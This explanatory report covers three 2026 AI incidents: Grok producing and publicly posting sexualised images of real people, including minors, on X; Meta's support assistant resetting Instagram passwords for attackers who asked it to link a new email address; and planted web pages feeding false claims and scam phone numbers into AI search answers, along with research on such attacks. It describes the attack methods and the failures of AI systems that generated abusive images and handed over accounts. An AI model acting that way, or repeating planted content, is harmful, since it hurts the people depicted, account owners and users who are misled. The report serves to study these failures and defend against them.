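By November, xAI, which had been renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence in October, was blaming deliberate attackers. In a statement quoted in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026), the company said the people who tried to make this material had broken its terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It also said that classifiers now screen every prompt before Grok generates an image and check every image afterwards.

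Some people did use jailbreaks. 404 Media reported in January on a Telegram channel devoted to them, and Virginia alleges that users traded them openly while Musk's companies failed to respond promptly. The company's account may well be accurate for people who wanted explicit images of minors, because Grok was more likely to refuse those requests.

Users typically got these images on X by asking Grok in a few plain words to remove someone's clothes or put the person in a bikini, not by bypassing a safeguard. According to Virginia's complaint, as described in the Associated Press article *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (OPB, 2026), the published system prompt told Grok to "assume good intent" and placed few restrictions on sexual content. X's own announcement of January 14 is stronger evidence that Grok had no working block on undressing real people, since X was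 only then introducing one, two weeks into the surge.

It is also unclear whether these requests worked against Grok's users or its operator, as a prompt attack does. In most of these exchanges, the users got what they wanted, and the victim was someone else who had only posted or appeared in a photograph. Whether the requests went against the operator's interests is disputed. Virginia argues that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature", meant to attract users to a product that trailed its rivals. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, did announce record engagement on January 6, but he didn't mention the images.

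The evidence that limits were missing is much stronger than the evidence that anyone left them out on purpose. The Washington Post, as cited by Vergnolle, reported that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, which would also be consistent with neglect. The states have yet to prove their allegations about Musk's motives at trial, and both complaints rely heavily on press reports.

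### What public tagging added

Tools for undressing people in photographs already existed, and some people promoted them on X. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh quoted a post asking readers whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes. Someone using a private tool to humiliate a person has to make the image, save it and publish it from their own account, whereas on X a single reply tagging Grok was enough to create the image and publish it under Grok's name.

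Grok's replies also showed the edited images to the people in them. Nwachukwu found users asking Grok to remove clothing in replies to women's own selfies, where their friends and followers could see the result. "Immediately delete this," one woman wrote on January 5 about an image of herself. Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, said in a video on X that Grok had "involuntarily undressed" her, DW reported. The attorneys general who wrote to xAI in January argued that Grok was driving harassment by making such content public "at the click of a button", according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General.

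The requests were public too, so other users could copy them. Nwachukwu found that users also advised one another on what to ask for. According to a Futurism timeline, by January 7 some users were requesting pictures of women in swastika bikinis, and one of their targets was a Holocaust survivor.

For comparison, Conger and colleagues cited Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok probably posted more than 43,000 sexualised images on an average day of the surge, although the totals are not equivalent because a video takes more work than an edited photograph. Removal was slower than posting. On January 15, a week after the study period ended, 29% of the images of children in the centre's sample were still available on X.

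Outsiders could count the images Grok posted publicly on X. Nobody outside the company can count those made in Grok's app or on its website, so the fall in public images does not show that people made fewer overall. According to Oregon's complaint, xAI and X sent 116,850 reports of suspected child exploitation to the US clearing house for such cases in December and 220,234 in January. But those reports are not a count of Grok images, and better detection could explain part of the rise. More than 90% of the 135,000 reports that xAI filed between September and December 2025 also initially lacked information that investigators needed.

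### Investigations and lawsuits

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. Malaysia and the Philippines restored access after xAI said it had added safety measures.

Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation a week later. UK law treats an AI image shared on a social network like any other user's post, but it exempts some chatbots that people use only in private, as the law firm Katten explained. On February 3, Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this case. It then announced a test of X and Grok using accounts run by its researchers, according to Digital Policy Alert.

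The case was still open on October 14, when Ofcom last updated its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content after X fixed a separate fault that let unverified accounts see some pornography. It had not issued a provisional finding but planned another update before the end of the year. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

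The European Commission opened its case on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The investigation was still pending on December 3. The Commission had fined X €120 million in December 2025 for other breaches, including deceptive design and poor advertising transparency, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*. A separate EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December 2026.

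In the United States, California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on January 16, and Digital Policy Alert's *California Attorney General investigation into xAI* lists the case as still under investigation. Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue, on November 23, after Musk's companies declined to sign a voluntary compliance agreement with Virginia. Both states accuse the companies of misleading consumers about Grok's safety. Virginia is seeking a court order to prevent further violations and up to $2,500 for each wilful violation, with the number of violations to be determined at trial.

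More than a dozen lawsuits by individuals are also under way, and SpaceX is suing at least two people whom it accuses of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. In Britain, the member of parliament Jess Asato is suing SpaceX over sexualised images that Grok users made of her. According to NDTV, the company argues in its defence that obviously fictitious, AI-generated content cannot breach anyone's right to privacy.

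## Meta's support assistant: Instagram accounts handed to attackers

Attackers used Meta's support assistant to reset the passwords of thousands of other people's Instagram accounts before Meta discovered the problem, more than six weeks after the first known break-in. They did this in private chats, whereas Grok's worst output was visible to anyone.

### An assistant that could reset passwords

Meta previewed the assistant in December 2025 and began releasing it on March 19, 2026, in countries where Meta AI was already available. In its launch announcement, Meta (2026) promised round-the-clock help, typically in under five seconds. The assistant could also act on a user's behalf, for example by reporting a scam, changing privacy settings or resetting a password. These actions were available on Facebook first, with Instagram to follow.

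Meta had also started offering the assistant to people who could not log in to Facebook or Instagram, beginning with selected cases in the United States and Canada. This is riskier than helping people who are logged in, because they have already shown some control of the account. For someone who is locked out, the system needs another way to establish who they are.

There was a real need for the assistant. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reported that people whose accounts had been stolen complained that they could not reach a human at Meta. Meta also had some evidence that automation helped. Its *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) reported that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts in the United States and Canada had risen by more than 30% that year. This was a relative increase, so it could mean a rise from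 50% to 65%.

In March, Meta said it was "rigorously testing" its new AI systems for support and content enforcement. It said one of them had stopped an account takeover after detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile.

### How a new email address led to a new password

Videos of the attack circulated on Telegram. The security journalist Brian Krebs (2026) described one that pro-Iranian hackers had released. The attacker used a VPN to make the connection seem to come from near the account owner's home. This helped to avoid Instagram's automated protections, and it would also have removed one of the warning signs in Meta's example.

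The attacker then requested a password reset, opened a chat with the assistant and asked it to link the account to a new email address. The system sent a one-time code to that address. After the attacker entered the code in the chat, the assistant offered an option to set a new password.

The code proved only that the attacker could read email sent to the new address. A code sent to an address already on file is better evidence of ownership, because normally only the account's owner can read it.

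Meta explained the incident in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated June 5. It said that people who were locked out of their accounts could ask the tool, called High Touch Support, to email them a password reset link. The tool was supposed to reject the request if the address they gave did not match the one on the account, but a bug in "a separate code path" caused it to send the link anyway.

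The letter mentions a reset link and the video shows a code, so they may describe different versions or stages of the process. In both, the system accepted an address not previously associated with the account.

### From April 17 to the notices

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists April 17 as the date of the breach and May 31 as the date Meta discovered it, 44 days later. Some attackers may have known about the weakness before the breach. Telegram users had been discussing it since March, according to 404 Media reporting cited in Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*. They may have discussed the method for weeks before anyone used it successfully, or Meta may have missed the earliest cases.

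Krebs reported that instructions for the attack began to spread across several Telegram channels on Sunday, May 31. Meta did not explain how it found the flaw, but the timing suggests this publicity, or the takeovers of famous accounts that weekend, alerted the company. Meta said it disabled the tool the same day and cancelled every outstanding reset link from the faulty process.

404 Media published its report on June 1, and Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the company had fixed the problem. Attacks reportedly continued after that announcement, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. An owner might not notice a stolen account for days, so some of these reports may concern accounts taken before the announcement. The reports therefore do not prove that the same method still worked.

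Meta required users of all potentially affected accounts to pass a security check before they could log in again. Whittaker (2026) reported in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* that Instagram had started sending people password reset notices by June 3. The Maine listing gives June 19 as the date of the formal notices, almost three weeks after the discovery. Meta did not offer identity theft protection.

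### Why the figures differ

Meta's filing to Maine's attorney general reported that 20,225 people were affected, including 30 Maine residents. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026), a New York Times article based on internal Meta documents, reported that the attack affected about 34,000 accounts and that hackers breached 20,000 of them. The two sources agree closely on the number of break-ins.

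Isaac and Tan did not explain what happened to the other 14,000 accounts. Most likely, attackers triggered a password reset but could not log in. Engadget reported that this happened with accounts protected by two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. Those owners would have had to deal with an unwanted reset but would have kept their accounts.

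Meta's figure covers accounts without two-factor authentication where someone had reset the password through the support tool and an unauthorised person had probably logged in. In its letter to Nebraska, Meta called that state's 37 cases an "upper bound" because some logins may have come from the real owners. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* explained that the same reasoning applies to the national total.

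Some reports presented Meta's upper bound as a minimum. Whittaker wrote that Meta had notified "at least" 20,225 people, and The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* (2026) used both "at least" and "upper bound" for the same number. Meta's description is better supported, but it depends on complete company records, because the total would omit any takeover that Meta's search missed.

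An intruder could have read private messages and seen the owner's date of birth, contact details and linked services. Meta said it did not know what personal information the attackers had viewed, if any.

### Whether two-factor authentication stopped the attack

Reports in the first few days disagreed about whether two-factor authentication stopped the attack. Quartz (2026), summarising a TechCrunch article, said the flaw let attackers bypass it. According to Krebs, the hackers who released the Telegram video said the method had failed against every account with two-factor authentication, even though Instagram's weakest version uses only a code sent by text message.

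Meta later said the same. Meta had a reason to play down the attack, but hackers showing off a method had little reason to invent a limitation, so the two statements together are fairly convincing. The confusion may have arisen because attackers could start a password reset on a protected account but not finish the takeover. If Quartz was right, Meta's total would be too low, because it leaves out every account with two-factor authentication.

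### The accounts that attackers wanted

The best-known victim was the Obama White House account, dormant since 2017, where attackers published posts that mocked Donald Trump and claimed the White House was "under Shiite control". Hackers used the account of the US Space Force's chief master sergeant to compare the war in Iran to American involvement in Vietnam. Attackers also took over the accounts of the beauty retailer Sephora, the home security company SimpliSafe and Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta.

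Other attackers wanted the usernames themselves. Short names are scarce and people pay for them, so a thief may be able to sell one even if the account has few followers. Borecraft's *Instagram’s AI support bot got talked into resetting strangers’ passwords*, a post on a small blog, named @hey and @jowo among those reportedly stolen. The hackers behind the Telegram video claimed that the names they had hijacked were worth more than half a million dollars, though this does not show that anyone paid that much.

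According to the internal documents, attackers changed the usernames on more than 3,500 accounts, or about one in six of those they breached. Changing an account's username can free the old one for use elsewhere, so many of these cases were probably attempts to resell names, although the documents do not record the attackers' motives.

### Whether it was prompt injection

Borecraft described the attack as prompt injection against an assistant with authority over people's identities. Willison (2026) disagreed, writing that it "hardly even qualifies" as prompt injection (the post has "prompt infection", presumably a slip). Willison criticized Meta for connecting a chatbot to a system in which one conversation was enough to take over an account.

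The attackers typed their requests themselves, so this was a direct prompt attack in the broad sense, but it was hardly a jailbreak. The video shows a plain request to link an email address, with no invented scenario or disguised command.

The account's real owner might have typed the same request. People often get locked out because they have lost access to an old email account, and they then need to add a new one. The chat alone could not show whether the owner or a thief was writing, so even a very capable model would have needed other evidence.

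Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) used an older computer security term, "confused deputy", which means a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. The term suits this case because it covers the whole system, and an ordinary web form missing the same check would have had the same weakness.

Meta also denied that the assistant was at fault, saying in its letter that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". Stone told the New York Times that some back-end checks had failed and that the incident "wasn't due to the AI agent itself".

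This explanation is plausible and fits the video. But Meta was expanding its use of AI agents at the time, so it had a reason to blame something other than the agents, and outsiders cannot inspect the code or the complete chats. The distinction between the agent and the back end also leaves out that people at Meta decided to let the assistant start account recovery for strangers who were not logged in, and did not make sure that the check on the address worked.

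### A fixed check or a more resistant model

If Meta's explanation is right, the main fix is an identity check outside the model. An ordinary program compares the address in the request with the one on file and refuses to send a reset link if they differ. An attacker can't change the result by rewording the request, because the program never reads the conversation.

If the model was at fault, the fix would be to train it to recognise and refuse suspicious requests. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs that chatbots are as eager to help as human support staff and as vulnerable to trickery. Training might reduce that weakness, but a small failure rate matters when attackers can keep trying. If a model wrongly approves one fraudulent request in a thousand, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes a thousand attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding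 at least once (1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.63).

In *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) doubted that Meta could solve the problem by blocking this one tactic. He argued that there are many others, that they "cannot be blocked as a class", and that chatbots built on language models are not trustworthy enough for this job. This is a strong argument against letting a model decide who owns an account. It is weaker if the model only collects the request and a separate program makes the decision, provided that the program works and the model cannot bypass it.

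However, a strict check would turn away honest people who can no longer read email at their old address, and they are among the people who most need help. Meta could ask them for other proof, or warn the old address and wait a few days before making the change. These measures would slow down a service that Meta had advertised partly for its speed. If a model judged the other proof, its reliability would again be in question.

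The two repairs match a division of work described by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). The forum wrote that companies deploying agents can use established controls, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and validating its inputs and outputs, while model developers are still working on defenses against prompt injection. Meta both develops the model and deploys the agent, but it could repair the address check without waiting for better models. Bankr's developers made a similar choice when they restored a fixed block on Grok's replies after the theft from Grok's wallet.

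### What Meta did next

In June, Meta promised to repair the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery processes across its platforms. The shutdown seems to have been narrow. According to internal documents that Isaac and Tan described, Meta decided to "leave all products on" and pause only one experiment, IG Forgot Password Chat, so other ways of reaching the assistant stayed open.

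Meta does not appear to have announced the paused tool's return. In September, its product page for the assistant still advertised password resets and help regaining access to an account, without mentioning the incident. Meta described these features as available on Facebook and "coming soon to Instagram", and said that help for logged-out users had begun in selected cases in the United States and Canada. It had used almost the same words in March, so the page is weak evidence of what people could do in September.

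Meta continued to expand AI support elsewhere. In August, it made an assistant the main source of help for outside programmers who build on its platforms (Lieberman, *Meta AI Developer Assistant Now Available for Developer Support*, 2026). It also hired three founders of the AI security company Virtue AI less than a month after the takeovers became public, but Axios linked the hiring to wider concern about AI safety (*Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security*, 2026).

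### Muse, an agent with more permissions

Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched on September 8, can send email, fill in forms and buy things for its user. It had passed 10 million accounts by late October, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026).

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes controls outside the main agent. Each person's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud that other people's agents cannot reach. A second agent, called Sentinel, runs separately on the same machine and must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Passwords and payment details stay in secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. Users choose which apps to connect and can, for example, let Muse read their email but not send any. They can also review a record of Muse's actions.

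Some of these controls would work even if an attacker completely misled the model. For example, a malicious web page cannot get Muse to reveal a password the model has never seen. It might still get Muse to misuse an account the user has connected, so Sentinel and the user's approval still matter. Muse asks for approval before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, but that helps only if the user reads the request carefully. The launch post does not explain whether Sentinel relies on a language model, which an attacker might also be able to mislead.

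The attackers in the Instagram case talked to the support assistant directly. Muse follows instructions from its own user but also reads web pages and messages written by strangers, so indirect prompt injection is a more obvious danger for it. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) covers an earlier version of the model behind Muse and includes tests of prompt injection in agent settings. The launch post for Muse describes its protections but gives no attack success rate for the finished product.

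Meta also promised to release a version later in 2026 that would encrypt the whole virtual machine with a key held only by the user. This would keep Meta from reading the user's data, but it would not by itself stop an injection, because the agent must still read a page or an email to act on it.

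## Google's AI answers: false claims and scam numbers planted on web pages

People have used planted content, which contains no instructions to the model, for both jokes and fraud. A BBC journalist got Google and ChatGPT to repeat a false claim that the journalist was a hot-dog eating champion, and scammers have got Google to give out their phone numbers as those of real companies. US investigators say AI answers sometimes supported the story of a man who falsely claimed to play professional football.

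### Data voids

Planted content works best when few other pages answer the question. A false page about Plato's main ideas would have to compete with many pages that largely agree with one another. But some search queries are data voids, meaning little or no reliable information about them exists online. If an attacker publishes a page that fits such a query, it may be the model's only source on the subject.

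Some data voids exist because nobody has had a reason to write about the subject. Others form when a new company or product appears, and impostors can publish about it almost as soon as its makers do. People also rarely publish a page to say that something does not exist. A company without a customer service line may never say so, and a sports league doesn't list people who falsely claim to be its players.

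### The hot-dog test

In early 2026, Lily Ray, an expert in search engine optimisation, told Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, that people were changing AI answers just by publishing articles on their own websites. In *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, an episode of a Scientific American podcast, Germain told his interviewer, Pierre-Louis, how he tested this.

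Germain posted an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, which gets little traffic. The article reported the results of a South Dakota contest that never took place and ranked him first, ahead of some invented journalists and some real ones who had let him use their names. The work took about 20 minutes, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact.

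Gizmodo pointed out that Google's data showed a flat line for search interest in the topic. This made the topic easy to dominate, but it also meant that very few people would have seen the false answer if Germain had not publicised it.

Germain also invented traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping. During the interview, Pierre-Louis searched Google for the best of them, and the AI Overview described two of Germain's fictional officers, one in Portland and one in Miami.

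Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to replace Germain in the AI answer by publishing an article about a later contest, which she had won, but the answer still named him as champion. He thought the main reason was that his BBC article and several blog posts had repeated his claim, even though the BBC article said it was false. If he is right, Notopoulos's article had to compete with existing pages on the topic, and news coverage that debunks a planted claim can help keep it in AI answers. However, this was only one attempt, and Germain said there could be other explanations.

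The commercial examples he found are more worrying. One AI answer about a medical product drew on a fake study that a company had put online, and some answers about personal finance drew on sponsored content. Germain also mentioned research on searches for the best product of some kind. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a blog post in which a company had ranked itself first. He did not name the study, and a citation does not show that ChatGPT recommended that company.

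Plenty of pages discuss the best accounting software, so a question about it is not strictly a data void. But companies that sell the software write many of those pages. A model that reads five of them may find broad agreement on what to look for but no independent opinion on which product is best.

Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about this kind of manipulation and were working on it. He partly believed them, since poor answers are bad for their business, but the critics he interviewed thought the companies were doing too little.

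### Scam phone numbers

Alex Rivlin, a business owner, wanted to book a shuttle for a cruise. According to Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray*, he searched Google for a 24-hour Royal Caribbean customer service number in the United States and called the number in the AI Overview. Gizmochina (2025) reported that the person who answered asked for a credit card to pay for the shuttle. Rivlin backed out when the supposed representative began asking for extra fees and more personal details.

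Android Central also described a case involving Swiggy Instamart, an Indian delivery service. The person who answered the phone asked the customer to share their screen and accept a money request through UPI, India's instant payment system. Instamart offers support only by chat, as the customer later found out, so any support number Google found on a web page was false.

*AI Search Summaries Are Being Manipulated by Scammers*, Morris's account of reporting by Wired, explains that scammers get their phone numbers into AI summaries by putting them on web pages that the summaries draw on. A phone number doesn't show who owns it, so if a page prints a scammer's number beside a company's name, the model can copy it accurately and still send the caller to the scammer. To catch the mistake, the system would have to check the number against a source that the scammer cannot edit, such as the company's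 own website.

Some wrong numbers come from the model itself. AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results* describes a man who began receiving voicemails meant for the police in Salem, including reports of erratic driving. His wife, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, said his number appeared nowhere else online and concluded that Google's AI had made up the police number. By contrast, the person who answered Rivlin's call was ready to pose as Royal Caribbean, which is good evidence that a scammer had planted that number.

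None of these accounts includes a count of victims. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, says people reported financial losses and unauthorised charges. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Reduce Publisher Traffic and Enable Fraud* (2025) adds that scammers exploited ChatGPT in the same way. An AI program wrote both summaries from news reports, so they are weak evidence for anything beyond those reports.

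Google knew about the scam phone numbers in its AI Overviews by August 2025, according to Android Authority. Seven months later, Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026) still warned readers about them, again drawing on Wired's reporting. Google had not eliminated the fake numbers by then, although they may have become rarer.

### The alleged NFL impostor

In August 2026, federal prosecutors in Oregon charged two men, Daejon Love and an alleged accomplice, with wire fraud and conspiracy. In *Man Posing As San Francisco 49er Charged* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Oregon alleges that the pair took about $1.3 million from women, most of whom Love had met through dating apps. Investigators have identified 26 victims and believe there are many more. The criminal complaint is only an accusation, and both men are presumed innocent.

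Prosecutors allege that Love often posed as a player for the San Francisco 49ers, a National Football League (NFL) team, and persuaded women to put money into investments that did not exist. Representatives of the league and the team told investigators that neither had ever employed him, according to an FBI affidavit described in *Men are larp-ing as NFL players to score dates and cash* (Hong, 2026).

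Love had presented himself on Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn as an injured football receiver. Some of the women became suspicious and looked him up online. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a court document on what they found. Investigators wrote that, because of Love's false posts, search engines and AI "occasionally stated that Love was a bonafide 49ers player".

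Love then used Google's answer as evidence. In a video described by Defector, he showed two screenshots of a Google AI result that called him a wide receiver for the 49ers, and said, "That's Google, that's not me, that's Google."

The official 49ers roster was public and did not include Daejon Love. But a roster lists only the players on the team, so a system searching for text about Love would mostly find what he had written. To notice that he was missing, as a careful person would, the AI system would have to look up the roster and treat the absence of his name as evidence.

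The AI answers were probably a small part of the alleged fraud, which began in February 2022, about two years before Google introduced AI Overviews. Prosecutors also describe fake bank balances, video calls with a pretend financial adviser and what victims believed were sincere romantic relationships. Their press release does not mention AI, and the word "occasionally" in the court document applies to ordinary search engines too. The passage Harrison Dupré quoted says only that Love's posts led to the false answers, though her article's headline suggests that he poisoned Google's answers on purpose. He may have written the posts for the women who followed him and discovered the AI Overview later.

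Even so, a woman who searched for Love's name was doing what fraud experts recommend, and the false answer may have removed a doubt that could have saved her money.

### Malicious sites in seven AI search engines

Anecdotes cannot show how often AI search repeats content from bad pages. In *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested seven products, but not Google's: ChatGPT Search, Perplexity Pro, Microsoft's Copilot, TextCortex, Grok and the Chinese assistants Doubao and Kimi.

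The team started with about 24,000 web addresses from three databases of online threats. After removing dead links and sites they could not confirm as harmful, they had 325 and chose 100 at random. These included phishing pages, which imitate trusted sites to steal information, as well as scams, malware and other harmful or illegal material. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate five keywords from each site's content. They entered these keywords into each search engine, then repeated the test after GPT-4o had reworded the keywords as a natural question. They checked the results by hand.

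The table shows how many of the 100 answers cited a malicious site without a warning.

| AI search engine | Keywords | Natural question |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grok | 41 | 44 |
| TextCortex | 34 | 29 |
| Kimi | 32 | 40 |
| Perplexity Pro | 26 | 18 |
| Copilot | 14 | 11 |
| ChatGPT Search | 12 | 5 |
| Doubao | 10 | 18 |

With natural questions, the number of answers that cited a malicious site without a warning barely changed across the seven products, from 169 out of 700 to 165. Four products improved by this measure, but the other three got worse. Luo and colleagues concluded that natural questions are generally safer.

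Users faced more risk when they entered a malicious site's address directly. Grok had listed many such sites among its sources without citing them in its answers. When the researchers gave it the addresses of 49 of these sites that it could open, it cited 48 of them in its replies, usually without a warning. This may be because the model treated the address as a request to read the page and report its contents.

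The researchers built every query from the contents of a site they already knew to be harmful, which made the search engine much more likely to find that site or one like it. These figures therefore do not mean that a quarter of ordinary AI answers lead to malicious sites. The researchers also tested the products around the end of 2024, and the companies have since replaced the underlying models. The large differences between products are more informative, because the researchers ran the same queries on all seven.

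The team also built websites and asked eight models on Perplexity about them. One site described a fictional cryptocurrency platform. Its instructions for programmers included code that would send the user's API key, a secret string of characters that gives access to an account, to the site's operator. All eight models repeated the code and told the user where to insert the key, with no warning. The researchers had not set up anything to receive the keys.

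A developer had already lost about $2,500 in a similar way in November 2024. The developer used code from ChatGPT that sent the private key of a cryptocurrency wallet to a fake website, and thieves emptied the wallet within 30 minutes.

In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues made an "official" website about an invented subject and, about three weeks later, an imitation with some of the facts reversed. The imitation described itself as official and warned readers not to trust the original. With all eight models, Perplexity accepted the imitation as real and warned users about the original. With six of them, it used information only from the imitation.

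Both experiments took place in complete data voids, since the researchers had made up the names and nobody else had written about them. A real bank has years of news coverage and links from other sites, which would give a search engine many more signals favoring the genuine website. The results are therefore more relevant to a newly launched company than to an established bank.

The researchers also tried a defence in which a second AI system checked the answers and their links. They applied it to 70 answers that had cited malicious sites without a warning, and only 12 still did so afterwards. But it also flagged 368 harmless addresses among the roughly 1,000 it checked. Rejecting so many good pages would make a search engine much less useful, and removing reliable sources could create new data voids.

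### One unreliable page among real results

In *SAFESEARCH*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) controlled more closely what the models read. They ran a real Google search for an ordinary question and added one unreliable page, written by a language model, to the results. By default, the model being tested received five real results followed by the added page. This design keeps harmful pages off the public web and tests every model against the same attack.

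The team made 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: misinformation, product promotion, biased claims, harmful advice and indirect prompt injection. They tried 17 models and ran each case three times. Another model judged whether each answer had the intended bad effect. It agreed with each of two human reviewers on at least 96% of a sample of 200 answers.

The attack success rate was highest, at 90.5%, for GPT-4.1-mini in the simplest design, where the system searches once for the user's exact words and gives the model the results. GPT-4.1-mini's rate fell to 77.8% when it could request up to three searches, and to 57.4% in a "deep research" system that split the question into parts and looked for gaps in what it had found. The lowest rate was 4.6%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could choose its own searches.

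Part of the improvement came from doing more searches. GPT-4.1-mini often stopped before reaching its search limit, and raising the limit from three to nine made almost no difference. When the researchers forced it to use every search, the attack success rate fell from about 50% with three searches to 37% with nine. Extra searches help when they find pages that contradict the false one, so they would probably help much less in a data void.

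Misinformation was the most serious risk overall, and the models resisted indirect prompt injection better. GPT-5, for example, never followed the injected instructions when it could choose its own searches, but some of the other unreliable pages misled it. Developers have trained models to be wary of commands in web pages, but planted claims contain no commands.

The bad answers still looked helpful. An automated rater scored how helpful each answer would seem to a user, without checking whether it was true. For systems that chose their own searches, the average score was 92.2 out of 100 with the unreliable page and 91.4 without it.

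The researchers tested two simple defences. A reminder that some websites might be unreliable made little difference. Filtering the search results with GPT-4.1-mini beforehand cut the attack success rate by about half, although the filter caught only 44% of the unreliable pages. The same model relied on such pages when answering questions, even though it could recognise some of them when that was its only task.

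Dong and colleagues warn that their rates measure how easily a model is misled under test conditions, not how often real products fail. They kept only cases in which the false page had already fooled a small model, Qwen3-8B, which raises the rates. But they used just one false page per question and did not ask for it to be especially persuasive. When they did ask for a more persuasive page, the attack worked more often.

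They also measured how often poor pages appear without an attack. In 8,933 Google results for made-up but realistic queries, GPT-4.1 classed 380 (4.3%) as probable content farms, which are sites that publish large amounts of shallow material to attract visitors. If these were spread evenly, a system that read five results would encounter at least one about 20% of the time (1 − 0.957<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.20). They probably cluster around certain subjects, which would make the risk much higher for some questions and lower for most.

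In another check, the team asked Qwen3-8B 1,000 yes-or-no questions about health, with and without web search. Searching changed 46 answers, and in most of those the model became more likely to endorse a risky treatment, often because of sources such as personal blogs. Larger models might do better.

The main tests date from September to November 2025, and newer models have since replaced both GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gap between those two suggests that the choice of model can make a great difference, but it can't be used to estimate the rate for the models in use at the end of 2026. The study also left out finished commercial products because the researchers needed to control the search results, so Google's AI Overviews may be safer or less safe than any of the systems tested.

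### Harmless answers with harmful links

An AI answer can also link people to harmful pages even if its text is acceptable. *When Search Goes Wrong* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method called CREST-Search to find such cases. The researchers trained a model to write questions that looked mostly innocent but were likely to make a search assistant cite hateful, violent, sexual or otherwise harmful material. They relied on existing web pages and did not plant any.

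Researchers tested search versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 1,500 questions. On average, 80.5% of the questions produced a harmful answer, a harmful citation or both. The best of four older attack methods, all designed for chatbots without web search, succeeded 11.6% of the time. In about three-quarters of the successful cases, only the cited page was harmful, so a filter that read just the answer would have missed the problem.

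The 80.5% figure applies to questions designed to cause trouble, not to what people normally ask. A page counted as harmful if either of two automated filters flagged it, and such filters may flag a news report about violence as well as a page that encourages it. All four models are now old, and the April 2026 version of the paper includes no newer ones.

Checking the text of an AI answer is not enough to catch planted content. A polite, accurate answer may still serve a scammer if the link beside it leads to the scammer's site.

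### How this differs from ordinary search spam

Scammers had tried for years to push fake phone numbers into search results before AI answers existed, as Tech Digest noted. Scamicide (2026), a website about fraud, warned that the voice assistants Alexa and Siri could also pass on fake numbers, because they take their information from the top of a search page. Giving users a single answer instead of a page of results was therefore already risky before language models wrote the answers.

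Like ordinary spam, the page also has to get past a ranking program, so publishing a false article does not guarantee success, as Notopoulos's failed attempt shows. State propaganda sites face the same obstacle and can try to exploit the same gaps.

The first few links on an ordinary results page attract most of the attention, but rank may matter less for AI answers. In tests by Dong and colleagues, the attack on GPT-4.1-mini succeeded 94.6% of the time when the false page came first among the pages the model read, and 90.5% when it came last. A spammer may therefore only need to get a page into the small group that the model reads. The researchers ran this test on only one model, and a weak one.

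AI answers also remove clues that a claim is unreliable. Someone who finds Germain's article in a list of links can see that it is on his own website and that he ranked himself first. An AI answer may repeat his claim in a neutral tone under Google's name. It often includes a link, but Germain said people were clicking on links less than before, and that Google's traffic to other sites had fallen by as much as 70% for some types of search.

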